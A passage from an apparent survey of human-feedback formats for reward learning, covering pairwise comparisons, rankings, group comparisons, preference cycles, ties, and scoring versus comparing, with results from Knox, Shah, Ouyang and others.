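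Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for imperfect answers depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes. The result also allows comparisons between stretches of different lengths, whereas real experiments normally use clips of equal length. With equal lengths, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both sums by the same amount and changes no answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the constant can still change the best policy. If a robot gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 makes this +1 per step, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal for ever. This can't happen if all attempts have the same length, and Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks. In small grid worlds where attempts could end early, Knox and colleagues found that the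 standard method did catastrophically badly without a correction.

Comparisons also can't determine the reward for events that can't happen during training. If a simulated cup contains no liquid, no pair of clips can show a spill. When the robot moves to a real kitchen, the reward model will still assign spills some value, but that value won't be based on the person's answers.

### Three ways to read the same answer

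The model so far assumes that the person chooses the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Christiano and colleagues encouraged this by telling contractors to judge only the events they saw. But people may also think about what will happen next. Two other models account for this by using the value of a state, which is the total reward the robot can expect from that point on.

The regret model assumes that people judge the quality of the robot's decisions. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the value of state s if the robot acts as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) is the value if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The sum of these regrets measures how far a clip falls short of the best behaviour. The third model, bootstrapped return, adds up the rewards inside the clip and the value that the person expects after it, though this expectation may be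 wrong.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left, into a dead end, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure. A person comparing the clips picks A because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure.

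| Assumed basis for the choice | Score of a clip | What a learner would conclude from the choice of A |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Σ r | One step costs less than two, so the choice needs no other explanation |
| Regret | −Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] | Going left was the better decision, so there must be something valuable on the left |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(last state) | The person expects a good future from the left-hand side, perhaps because of a mistaken belief |

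When a learner has the real layout, the regret model assumes that the person knows it too, so the learner treats a choice based on a false belief as evidence of what the person wants. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under the third model, enough comparisons can separate what people want from what they believe will happen. The proof assumes that people expect the effects of a clip to fade in the long run. This assumption fits poorly with permanent damage, which is often what a safety designer worries about most.

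Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on 1,812 answers from 50 people. The participants learned the rules of a delivery game, with every reward given in dollars, and then compared short routes. The average loss was 0.62 for the sum-of-rewards model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models gave a typical answer a probability of about 54 and 57 per cent, respectively. The regret model also led to good policies more often when there were few answers. With larger sets, both models always came close to the best possible result.

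People also seem to look ahead when judging Enduro, since they gave credit for approaching a car before overtaking it. Marklund and Van Roy point to another of the 2017 results, in which robots trained on 1,400 answers from a program did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to favour behaviour that usually leads to reward. The program chose its answers by adding up the rewards inside each clip, so this result is not evidence of how people choose.

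Judging decisions can reveal a preference that judging outcomes cannot. In the laptop example, the robot's only route passes over the laptop, with a one in ten chance of a spill. One clip shows the robot crossing without a spill, and the other shows it staying put. Somebody who judges only the outcome will prefer the crossing whether a spill is worth −100 or −1. Somebody who judges the decision will prefer staying put if a spill is worth −100 and crossing if it is worth −1. Their answer therefore distinguishes two reward functions that give the same ranking of outcomes. However, the person has to know roughly how likely a spill is, and the learning algorithm has to treat the answer as a judgement of the decision.

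### When people don't fit the model

People may not follow any of these models exactly. Their preferences may even be circular, so that no set of scores can explain them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the scores that match the preferences most closely. It gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data, so the choice of questions can affect what the system learns, even with unlimited answers.

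Pukdee and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on artificial data. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted answer probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 when they didn't. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the extra error came from the model's poor fit, and more answers would not have removed it. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may also fit poorly when someone wrote the preferred reply by editing the rejected one, because the two replies are then not independent.

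Their analysis also helps explain why some sets of comparisons are more informative than others. Two options are easier to order correctly when their scores are far apart, but the pairs in the data also need to connect the options that the reward model will judge later. For example, a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from the SHP dataset judged a set of general instruction-following replies with 78 per cent accuracy. Models trained on two datasets with more safety-related pairs reached 74 and 75 per cent, even though they separated the replies in their own pairs more clearly. The pairs in those two datasets were less well connected to the test replies.

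A designer can try to get people to answer in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants saw each route's sum of rewards or its regret on the screen, and others learned to calculate one of these figures before they started. Both methods brought people's answers significantly closer to the intended model. Showing the figures is only useful as a test, because in practice nobody knows the true reward in advance.

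Changing the question is much easier. Some people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the first wording moved answers slightly but significantly towards the sum of rewards, while the second had no significant effect on how closely answers followed the regret model. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a different model shifted answers towards regret instead.

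Training didn't always carry over to another game. People trained to add up rewards kept doing so in the new game, but people trained to calculate regret followed the regret model no more closely than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the regret group was tired. In the original game, people trained to add up rewards followed the sum-of-rewards model more closely than untrained people did, but the reward functions learned from the trained group's answers led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to identify some rewards, which also causes problems when attempts can end early.

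### Making comparisons cheaper without narrowing the answers

Choosing goal states took fewer queries than the 2017 comparisons, but narrowing the format is not the only way to save human effort. Comparisons now take less effort too, with the same set of allowed answers. In the method of Metcalf and colleagues, one part of the reward model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. This part can train on every step of practice, so it needs no human answers. A simple final layer then learns the reward from comparisons. The reward model gives similar representations to actions with similar consequences, so an answer about one of them also informs its reward estimates for the others.

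They started from PEBBLE, a more efficient successor to the 2017 method, and tried two versions of the prediction task. In the table, a score of 1 means the system did as well over the course of training as one that had the true reward from the start.

| Task | Fewer answers: PEBBLE | Fewer answers: first version | Fewer answers: second version | More answers: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (50 or 500 answers) | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
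| Four-legged walking (50 or 500) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah running (50 or 500) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Pressing a button (2,500 or 10,000) | 0.37 | Failed | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (2,500 or 10,000) | 0.15 | Failed | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The gains on the walking and running tasks are large, but the tenfold saving is only approximate. With 50 answers, the better version beat PEBBLE's result with 500 on one of the three tasks and fell short on the other two. Neither version was best on all three, so a designer would have to know which to use. A rival method, Meta-Reward-Net, reached 0.83 on four-legged walking with 50 answers, a figure that the paper's abstract attributes to the new method. The robot-arm tasks improved less, perhaps because successive moments in them look much alike, which gives the network less to learn from. A program gave all the answers,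 so these results don't show how much human time the method would save.

The system can also ask better questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this with a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot starts with ten demonstrations and identifies which aspects of the task they taught badly. A demonstrator might have kept the cup away from the laptop but paid little attention to the person's safety. In that case, the robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance to the person, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then chooses the pair of clips whose comparison should be most informative, usually two that differ in how close the cup comes to the person.

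In simulations of this task and a similar one, starting from these corrected beliefs gave 13 per cent better results than the standard method after five queries and 11 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 31 per cent, in one case after four queries. However, on some of the 2017 tasks, asking about the pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked worse than asking about random pairs.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to answer ten queries on each of two versions of the coffee task. In some rounds, the robot also told them which aspect it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Both the corrected beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. People found queries with explanations easier to answer and less work. The study simplified the robot's task by telling it exactly which aspect the demonstrations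 had missed, which a real robot could get wrong.

The explanations also narrowed what people could express. When the robot asks about the distance to the person, it assumes the answer reflects only that distance, so it learns nothing about how to balance that distance against keeping the cup away from the laptop. In simulations with one neglected aspect, the results improved over the first few queries and then got worse. Some participants noticed the problem, and one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named aspect over the others.

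It is therefore hard to attribute the reduction in queries from goal picking to its narrow format alone. With a better reward model, 50 comparisons were enough for substantial progress on walking and running, while goal picking used 100 queries on similar tasks. The simulators and measures of success were different, so these results don't establish which format needs fewer queries. They do show that a designer can greatly reduce the number of queries without removing any of the answers a person can give.

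### What one comparison cannot say

A person can't use a comparison to say that both clips are bad. Suppose the robot spills coffee on a laptop in one clip and on a child in the other. The person picks the laptop clip, and the reward model raises that clip's score relative to the other's. Answering "tie" doesn't help, because it means the same thing for two spills as for two perfect deliveries. The reward model needs other comparisons to learn that both spills are worse than doing nothing, so a designer could include a robot standing still in some pairs. A similar problem came up with Atari clips, where the instructions were to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead when it began.

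The system also can't learn from the fact that two clips are hard to compare, because the 2017 experiments left every "can't tell" answer out of the data. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to give that answer as little as possible. It covered both clips in which the pendulum was off the screen and clips that people found hard to evaluate. But someone torn between a fast delivery close to a child and a slow one further away may have a serious reason to hesitate.

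The person also can't explain the choice or say how strong the preference is. If one clip shows a slower robot, a more upright cup and a wider path round the laptop, the learner has to infer from other pairs which of these mattered. It can do this only if the clips vary enough. If the robot always slows down when it takes the wider path, every answer that favours protecting the laptop also favours moving slowly. A robot trained on those answers might move slowly but still carry the cup straight over the laptop.

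## Ranking several options at once

Judging language models takes a lot of reading, so a designer can ask people to rank several replies to the same prompt. Each reply they read then counts in several comparisons.

OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. OpenAI chose rankings to collect comparisons faster, but did not test them against comparisons of separate pairs.

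### How many answers a ranking contains

Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs and trained the reward model to predict the winner of each pair, using the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but these are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

| Replies ranked | Possible orders | Bits, at most | Pairs in the ranking | Texts to read if every pair came separately |
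|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4.58 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 | 72 |

A ranking of nine texts gives about half a bit of information per pair. The saving comes from reading nine texts instead of the 72 needed to compare all 36 pairs separately, and from assuming that the person's answers are consistent.

When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training answers too closely and doing worse on new ones. Each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so this overlap made the model train on the same texts repeatedly. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation because the model had to score each reply only once. A batch of 64 prompts with nine replies each could then contain 2,304 pairs, but no more than about 1,180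 bits of information.

### Fitting the whole order

The Plackett-Luce model avoids splitting the ranking. It describes a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If the options are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ᵢ exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(i+1)) + … + exp(r(K))]

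where the product runs over i from 1 to K − 1. Each factor is the general choice formula with β set to 1, and with two options the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

With β at 0.1, a person ranking the four outcomes of the cup delivery puts A first 49 per cent of the time, then prefers B to C and D 65 per cent of the time, and almost always puts C above D, the spill. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is therefore 0.49 × 0.65 × 1, or about 32 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of the six separate pairs gives only 28 per cent, because independent answers can also contradict one another.

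Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the estimates from both methods approach the true reward function as the number of rankings grows. With very many rankings, fitting the whole order is more precise. The proof assumes that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, that the rankings are short, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with limits on their size. InstructGPT's reward model could adjust its features as well as their weights, so the proof covers only a simplified version of it.

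With fewer rankings, the theory doesn't show which method is better. The error bound for whole rankings gets worse as the rankings get longer, while the bound for split pairs does not, but Zhu and colleagues think this is probably because the proof is loose. They also show that a precise method can still produce a bad policy. In a constructed example with four actions, a policy that simply maximises the learned reward stays clearly worse than the best one, however many comparisons it learns from. To address this, they lower the estimated reward of options that rarely appear in the data.

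Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared training language models on pairs with training them on whole rankings of five replies. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They then measured how closely the trained model's own ordering of replies matched the target, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The smallest model scored 0.031 before training, 0.100 after training on pairs and 0.113 after whole rankings. On two other models, whole rankings added only 0.005 over pairs.

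Both methods trained for the same number of steps, which may have favoured whole rankings, since each ranking of five splits into ten pairs. A different training objective for whole rankings raised the smallest model's score to 0.165, so the choice of objective mattered more than whether the ranking was split. A reward model supplied all the rankings, so the experiment did not measure how long people take to rank options.

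### Comparing groups of behaviours

Ordering many video clips is slow, so in two robotics projects people compared groups of clips without ordering the clips within each group.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviours close together. The person selects two groups, removes or moves any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program then pairs clips across the two groups, forming as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. One answer about two groups of eight therefore produces eight recorded preferences.

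Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught the simulated Hopper robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparisons.

| | Ordinary pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

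The groups led to a better robot in seven of the ten cases, but the difference in average reward was not statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful, but harder to use. The 86.7 per cent figure counts the pairs the program generated, so it doesn't show that people made more judgements or conveyed that much more information.

Tests with simulated raters help to explain the result. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences, groups suggested by the program led to significantly worse robots than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated rater led to slightly better robots than ordinary pairs, but the difference was not significant. Comparing groups thus produced more preferences, but each was less useful, and part of the benefit came from choosing what to compare. When the team formed every possible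 pair between the two groups, the robots often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), Hwang, Weihs and colleagues report that group comparison was 17.8 per cent more effective than ordinary pairs. They trained a simulated household robot to search for objects under any weighting of five aims: saving time, taking short paths, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety. They used people's answers only to choose the weights for a given scenario, such as a user who is late for a meeting. All the trajectories in a group came from similar weights, to make the difference in priorities between groups easier to see.

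| Each query compares | Answers | Trajectories shown | Similarity to experts' weights (1 = same proportions) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory with one | 50 | 100 | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| Two with two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| Five with five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 | 58.8% |

Participants read a scenario and saw two trajectories, one produced for that scenario and one for another. The win rate is how often they preferred the matching one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The reported 17.8 per cent is the relative increase from 55.2 to 65.0 per cent. The win rate measures how well the behaviour fitted the scenario, not how much time people saved. People gave half as many answers but had to watch just as many trajectories.

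The learning methods also differed. Each group answer ruled out a region of possible weights, while the ordinary pairs went into a standard Bradley-Terry fit. Hwang and colleagues therefore show that the group format and its learning method worked in combination, but not how much of the improvement came from the format. In either format, nobody could express a wish that the five aims didn't cover, such as keeping away from a sleeping child.

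### When preferences go round in a circle

Comparing four options in pairs takes six comparisons, which allow 64 sets of answers if every answer names a winner. Only 24 of these sets are consistent with a ranking. The other 40 each contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking cannot express these cycles, so it carries at most 4.58 bits, compared with 6 bits for the six comparisons.

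Many cycles are mistakes. With β at 0.1, a person whose rewards for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0 has consistent preferences, but comparing the options in three separate pairs still produces a cycle about 21 per cent of the time. Ranking all three together makes the person resolve the contradiction, and no real preference is lost. Repeating the questions can show whether a cycle is noise. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and the mistakes are independent, cycles run in both directions equally often, so a cycle that keeps running in the same direction needs another explanation.

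The person may weigh several qualities by a simple rule. Suppose they compare three routes for a robot and prefer one route to another when it is better on at least two of three qualities.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Z | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The person prefers route Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. They are applying the rule correctly, so the cycle will recur however often they answer. A ranking would hide the cycle, and the order they settled on might depend on which two routes they looked at first. But the robot can't use the cycle to choose a route either. A designer would learn more by asking how much speed the person would give up for safety.

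The same table can also describe three people who disagree, with each column showing one person's ranking of the routes. Each person is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, because a different two of the three prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. The ranking format loses nothing here, since the pooled rankings still contain the cycle, but fitting a single reward model to all three people does lose information. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair only if there are no such cycles.

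They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of replies grows, provided at least three people rank them. The proof assumes that each person's ranking is partly random and that no reply is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest. Real raters may agree more than the proof assumes. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so cycles were possible, but the figure doesn't show how many there were. A cycle can be harmless if it involves only mediocre replies and a majority prefers some other reply to each of them. Under the same assumptions, however, such an overall winner becomes less likely as replies are added.

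Liu and colleagues analyse an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced. A neural network predicts which of two replies people would prefer, without giving either a score. Two language models then compete to produce the preferred reply. With the three routes, the solution is to choose each a third of the time, since no other strategy beats this mixture more than half the time. Ordinary RLHF, with enough optimisation, would choose one route every time. But Nash learning protects minority preferences only when no reply beats every other. If one does, even by a narrow majority, Nash learning also produces only that reply.

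*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) presents a model with one part that gives each reply an overall score and another that represents cycles. Such a model can learn cycles from separate pairs or from the pooled rankings of several people, but not from one person's strict ranking, which contains none.

### Ties and options that people cannot compare

A strict ranking also doesn't allow ties. Allowing ties among four replies raises the number of possible answers from 24 to 75, and the maximum information per answer from 4.58 to 6.2 bits. InstructGPT's interface encouraged contractors to tie replies of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training. The reward model could still learn from how each tied reply compared with the others. But if all the replies to a prompt were equally harmful, every pair was a tie and the prompt contributed nothing. The contractors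 also scored each reply from 1 to 7 and marked problems such as harmful advice, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model only on the order.

Newer work often avoids ties too. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which neighbouring replies had clearly different scores, and the household robot's users could skip a query but not record a tie. But statisticians have methods for handling ties, including an extension of the Plackett-Luce model that Henderson published in 2025.

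Two options can also be hard to compare without being equally good. Suppose one reply to a medical question gives an exact dose that somebody could misuse, and another refuses and leaves a patient without help. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to either, such as clearer wording, should make the person ranking them prefer the improved one. If the person still can't choose, then the replies shouldn't be recorded as a tie.

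When a person hesitates between two replies, a ranking still forces them to put one above the other or call them equal. If they pick an order, the training data give that preference the same weight as an obvious one. A designer could let people leave some pairs unordered and train only on the pairs they order. This is easy when rankings are split into pairs, but the Plackett-Luce formula needs a complete order.

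## Scoring or comparing: seven experiments with paid raters

Comparisons and rankings are ordinal feedback, which gives only an order. Scores are cardinal feedback, which also shows how good each option is. A score on a scale with 100 values carries up to 6.6 bits of information and a comparison at most one, and a designer can always turn scores into an order. These facts alone might suggest that comparisons could be better only by being quicker to give. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

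### Seven tasks in two formats

Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned to score or compare. Everyone received 20 cents. People who scored answered each question with a number, such as the distance in miles between two cities. People who compared saw the questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer, such as the pair of cities that was farther apart.

To compare the two formats, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive questions had received the higher number. They counted a tie as half an error, as if the person had guessed. The advertising taglines and search results had no correct answers, so the "error" for those tasks is the share of answers that disagreed with one another, which includes differences in taste.

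*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports revised results. The table gives these, with the 2014 figure in brackets where it differs. Times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Questions | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Seconds, comparing | Seconds, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% (18%) | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
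| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% (46%) | 84 | 144 (305) |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 8 | 40% | 42% (46%) | 316 (144) | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% (31%) | 66 | 134 |
| Quality of taglines | 10 | 44% (29%) | 42% (31%) | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 31% (22%) | 35% (27%) | 105 | 185 |

In the 2014 version, comparisons had their strongest result on distances between cities. The error rate was 17 per cent for comparing and 46 per cent for scoring, and the times were 84 and 305 seconds. Most of that advantage disappeared in the revision. The revision also gives 144 seconds as the time for scoring distances, whereas the 2014 version gave it for comparing spelling, so the original table may have had two entries in the wrong places.

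In the revised results, comparing produced fewer errors on six of the seven tasks. The gap was large only for circles and piano notes. On the other four, it was between two and four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 50 people per format.

### Why an order made from scores can be worse

According to the data processing inequality, a theorem, processing data cannot add information to it. So if people compared two circles by privately scoring both and checking which number was higher, asking for the scores would never give a worse order than asking for the comparison. Scores clearly did give a worse order for circles, and Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by scoring first.

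Suppose one circle fills 28 per cent of its box and another fills 30. A rater who estimates each area separately may be off by five points on both, and those errors can easily reverse the order. Seeing the circles side by side, the rater doesn't need to know either area to tell which is larger. Ties probably add to the problem, because a rater who likes round numbers may answer "30" for both and hide a difference they could have seen.

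Scores also have a calibration problem, because people use the same scale differently. A strict person might give a good delivery of the cup 4 out of 7, while a generous person gives a clumsy delivery 5. A learner that pools their scores would rank the clumsy delivery higher. A designer could subtract each person's average score, but this would also remove a real difference if the strict person saw worse attempts. Comparisons avoid the problem because the same person judges both options.

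This can't explain much of the error in the table, because each order came from two consecutive answers by the same person, and someone who tends to score high will raise both scores without changing their order. But a rater whose standard shifts from one question to the next would still make mistakes.

### Did comparing save time?

On every task, people who compared took only 44 to 73 per cent of the time that scoring took. But they may have answered fewer questions, since ten photographs, for example, need ten age estimates but make only five separate pairs. Shah and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, so the table below shows the time per answer if there were as many comparisons as scores, and if there were half as many.

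| Task | Seconds per score | Seconds per comparison, same number | Seconds per comparison, half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 7.2 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Ages | 7.0 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Distances | 9.0 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Spelling | 65.6 | 39.5 | 79.0 |
| Piano notes | 13.4 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Taglines | 34.2 | 25.1 | 50.2 |
| Search results | 9.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

If pairing items halved the number of answers, each comparison took longer than a score on five of the seven tasks, about as long on the piano-note task, and slightly less time on the age task. The time saved would then come from asking fewer questions.

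Halving is the natural reading for the photographs, because the comparisons didn't link all ten of them. It fits the other tasks less well. The comparisons of distances, spelling and piano notes did link all the items, so people must have made extra comparisons or seen different pairings. And 25 circles can't be divided evenly into pairs. The experiments therefore show that people got through a set of items faster by comparing, but not that making one comparison takes less time than giving one score.

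### When less noise outweighs less information

Comparisons could contain fewer mistakes than scores and still be less useful, because each one carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately one can estimate the quality of every option from each format.

Suppose there are d options, and option j has a quality wⱼ between −B and B. People give n answers in total, spread evenly over the options when they score and over all the pairs when they compare. Each answer includes random noise from a normal distribution:

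- A score is wⱼ + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σc.
- A comparison favours option j over option k if wⱼ − wₖ + noise is above zero, where the noise has standard deviation σo.

The rule for comparisons is the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. Accuracy here means the average squared error per option, using the best possible estimation method on the hardest possible set of qualities. With enough answers, the errors are

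Scores: error = σc² · d/n

Comparisons: 0.0008 · κ · σo² · d/n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) · σo² · d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σo) · [1 − Φ(2B/σo)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Φ(2B/σo) is therefore the chance that a person correctly prefers the best possible option to the worst, and κ (kappa) is that chance multiplied by the chance that they wrongly prefer the worst.

The error for scores contains the factor d/n because each option receives n/d scores, and averaging m independent scores divides the squared noise by m. The result for comparisons contains the same factor, so doubling the number of answers halves the error for scores and both limits on the error for comparisons. Once there are enough answers, the better format therefore depends on the noise in each answer and the spread of the qualities, not on the number of answers or options. Shah and colleagues suggest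 measuring the noise in a small trial of both formats, using questions with known answers, before choosing one.

The limits are too loose to show which method is better in most cases. If B and σo are both 1, κ is 0.022, the upper constant is about 10,100 and the lower one is 0.000018. On a quality scale from −1 to 1, σc would then have to be above 100 for the theorem to guarantee that comparisons are better, or below 0.004 for it to guarantee that scores are.

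In simulations with B and σo still at 1, Shah and colleagues found in 2015 that the constant for comparisons was between 0 and 9. At 9, comparisons would be better if scores had more than three times as much noise, and at 1 they would be better if scores were any noisier than comparisons. Lee and Courtade later narrowed the gap by proving better lower limits in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

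The theorem also ignores how long each answer takes, so a designer with a fixed number of hours should multiply the squared noise by the seconds per answer. And it assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way, which favours scores over comparisons.

Scores have one clear advantage in the theorem, because their error doesn't depend on how far apart the options are. The error of comparisons grows without limit as B increases, since comparisons give little information about the size of very large differences. A score could separate a spill worth −100 from one worth −200, but only if the scale extends that far, and on a form that runs from 1 to 7 both spills get a 1.

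Shah and colleagues also tested the prediction by repeatedly pooling the answers of five people from each format.

| Task | Average squared error, comparing | Average squared error, scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 |

Scores did slightly better than comparisons for spelling, where the two formats had similar error rates, and worse for piano notes, where scores had been noisier. The result for distances is harder to trust because it is identical in the 2014 and 2015 papers, although the reported error rate for scores fell from 46 per cent in the first to 20 per cent in the second. The order recovered from the pooled distance scores was right for only about 54 per cent of pairs, which fits the 2014 error rate much better than the 2015 one.

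### Good or bad in itself

Raters can report that two attempts are both bad if they score each one, or just sort them into "good" and "bad", but not if they only compare them.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such answers to train simulated robots. The person watches one clip at a time and puts it in one of several classes, which may be as few as two. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over the clip and rescales the total, so that the worst clip rated so far gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then predicts the probability that the person will choose class i:

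Q(i) = exp(−k · (R − bᵢ) · (R − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k · (R − bⱼ) · (R − bⱼ₊₁))

R is the rescaled total, bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of class i, and k controls how sharply the prediction switches from one class to the next. The most likely class is the one whose boundaries contain R. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual ratings more likely.

The method sets the boundaries between ratings according to the person's habits. If someone has called 70 per cent of the clips bad, the lowest 70 per cent of totals count as bad. This calibrates the scale for a strict or a generous person, but it wouldn't fix the disagreement between the two if their ratings went into the same dataset. The experiments didn't test that case, because each participant trained a separate robot.

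Twenty people took part. Seven taught the HalfCheetah to run, seven taught a swimming robot to move forward, and six taught the Hopper to do a backflip. Everyone spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

Participants gave 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. Since both kinds of answer carry at most one bit, rating could supply more information per minute. However, each comparison involved two clips, so participants got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing. Comparing was therefore slower per answer but faster per clip. Most of the Mechanical Turk tasks show the same pattern if pairing halved the number of answers there.

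The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, although one participant's ratings produced a HalfCheetah that failed badly. When White and colleagues looked only at the three most successful participants for each robot, ratings produced better results than comparisons, but this is weak evidence because they selected those participants after seeing the results. Training the backflip worked with both formats. Participants found comparisons more demanding and frustrating, but said they liked the two formats equally.

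In this method, "good" and "bad" don't correspond to fixed amounts of reward, because the method rescales every total and moves the boundaries. If every clip so far is rated "bad", the reward model can learn almost nothing, because the labels don't show which clips were less bad. A person reading those ratings would still learn that the robot isn't ready to carry hot cups, which they couldn't learn from comparisons alone.

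Ratings also lose differences within a class. Spilling coffee on a laptop and spilling it on a child are both bad, so a two-class scale gives the robot no reason to prefer one to the other. A single comparison would show which the rater thinks is worse. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which quickly separate good behaviour from bad, and then using comparisons to refine the reward.

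A designer who prefers comparisons can get some of the same information by comparing every attempt with a fixed reference, such as a robot standing still. This loses little accuracy. Shah and colleagues prove that the error grows at the same rate whether people compare one option with all the others or compare every possible pair. Comparing each option only with its neighbours in a chain is much less accurate, because the errors build up along the chain. The proof requires the options to be reasonably close in quality, so a reference that always wins or always loses would be little help in measuring how good the others are.

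Rating behaviour directly is an old idea. In TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone published in 2009, a person rates particular actions in particular states positively or negatively. White and colleagues describe the system as generally taking the action it predicts will get the most approval. This can work if the person considers an action's later consequences when rating it. If people praise only the immediate result, a robot that ignores later consequences may take the short way over the laptop. White and colleagues note that this approach may not find the best policy in tasks with continuous movement.

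A person's standards may also change during training. Jeon and colleagues pointed out that people tend to reward a robot relative to what they expected. A clumsy half-flip might count as good in the first five minutes and bad after half an hour. White and colleagues list such inconsistency and fatigue as open problems.

### How the scale changes the score

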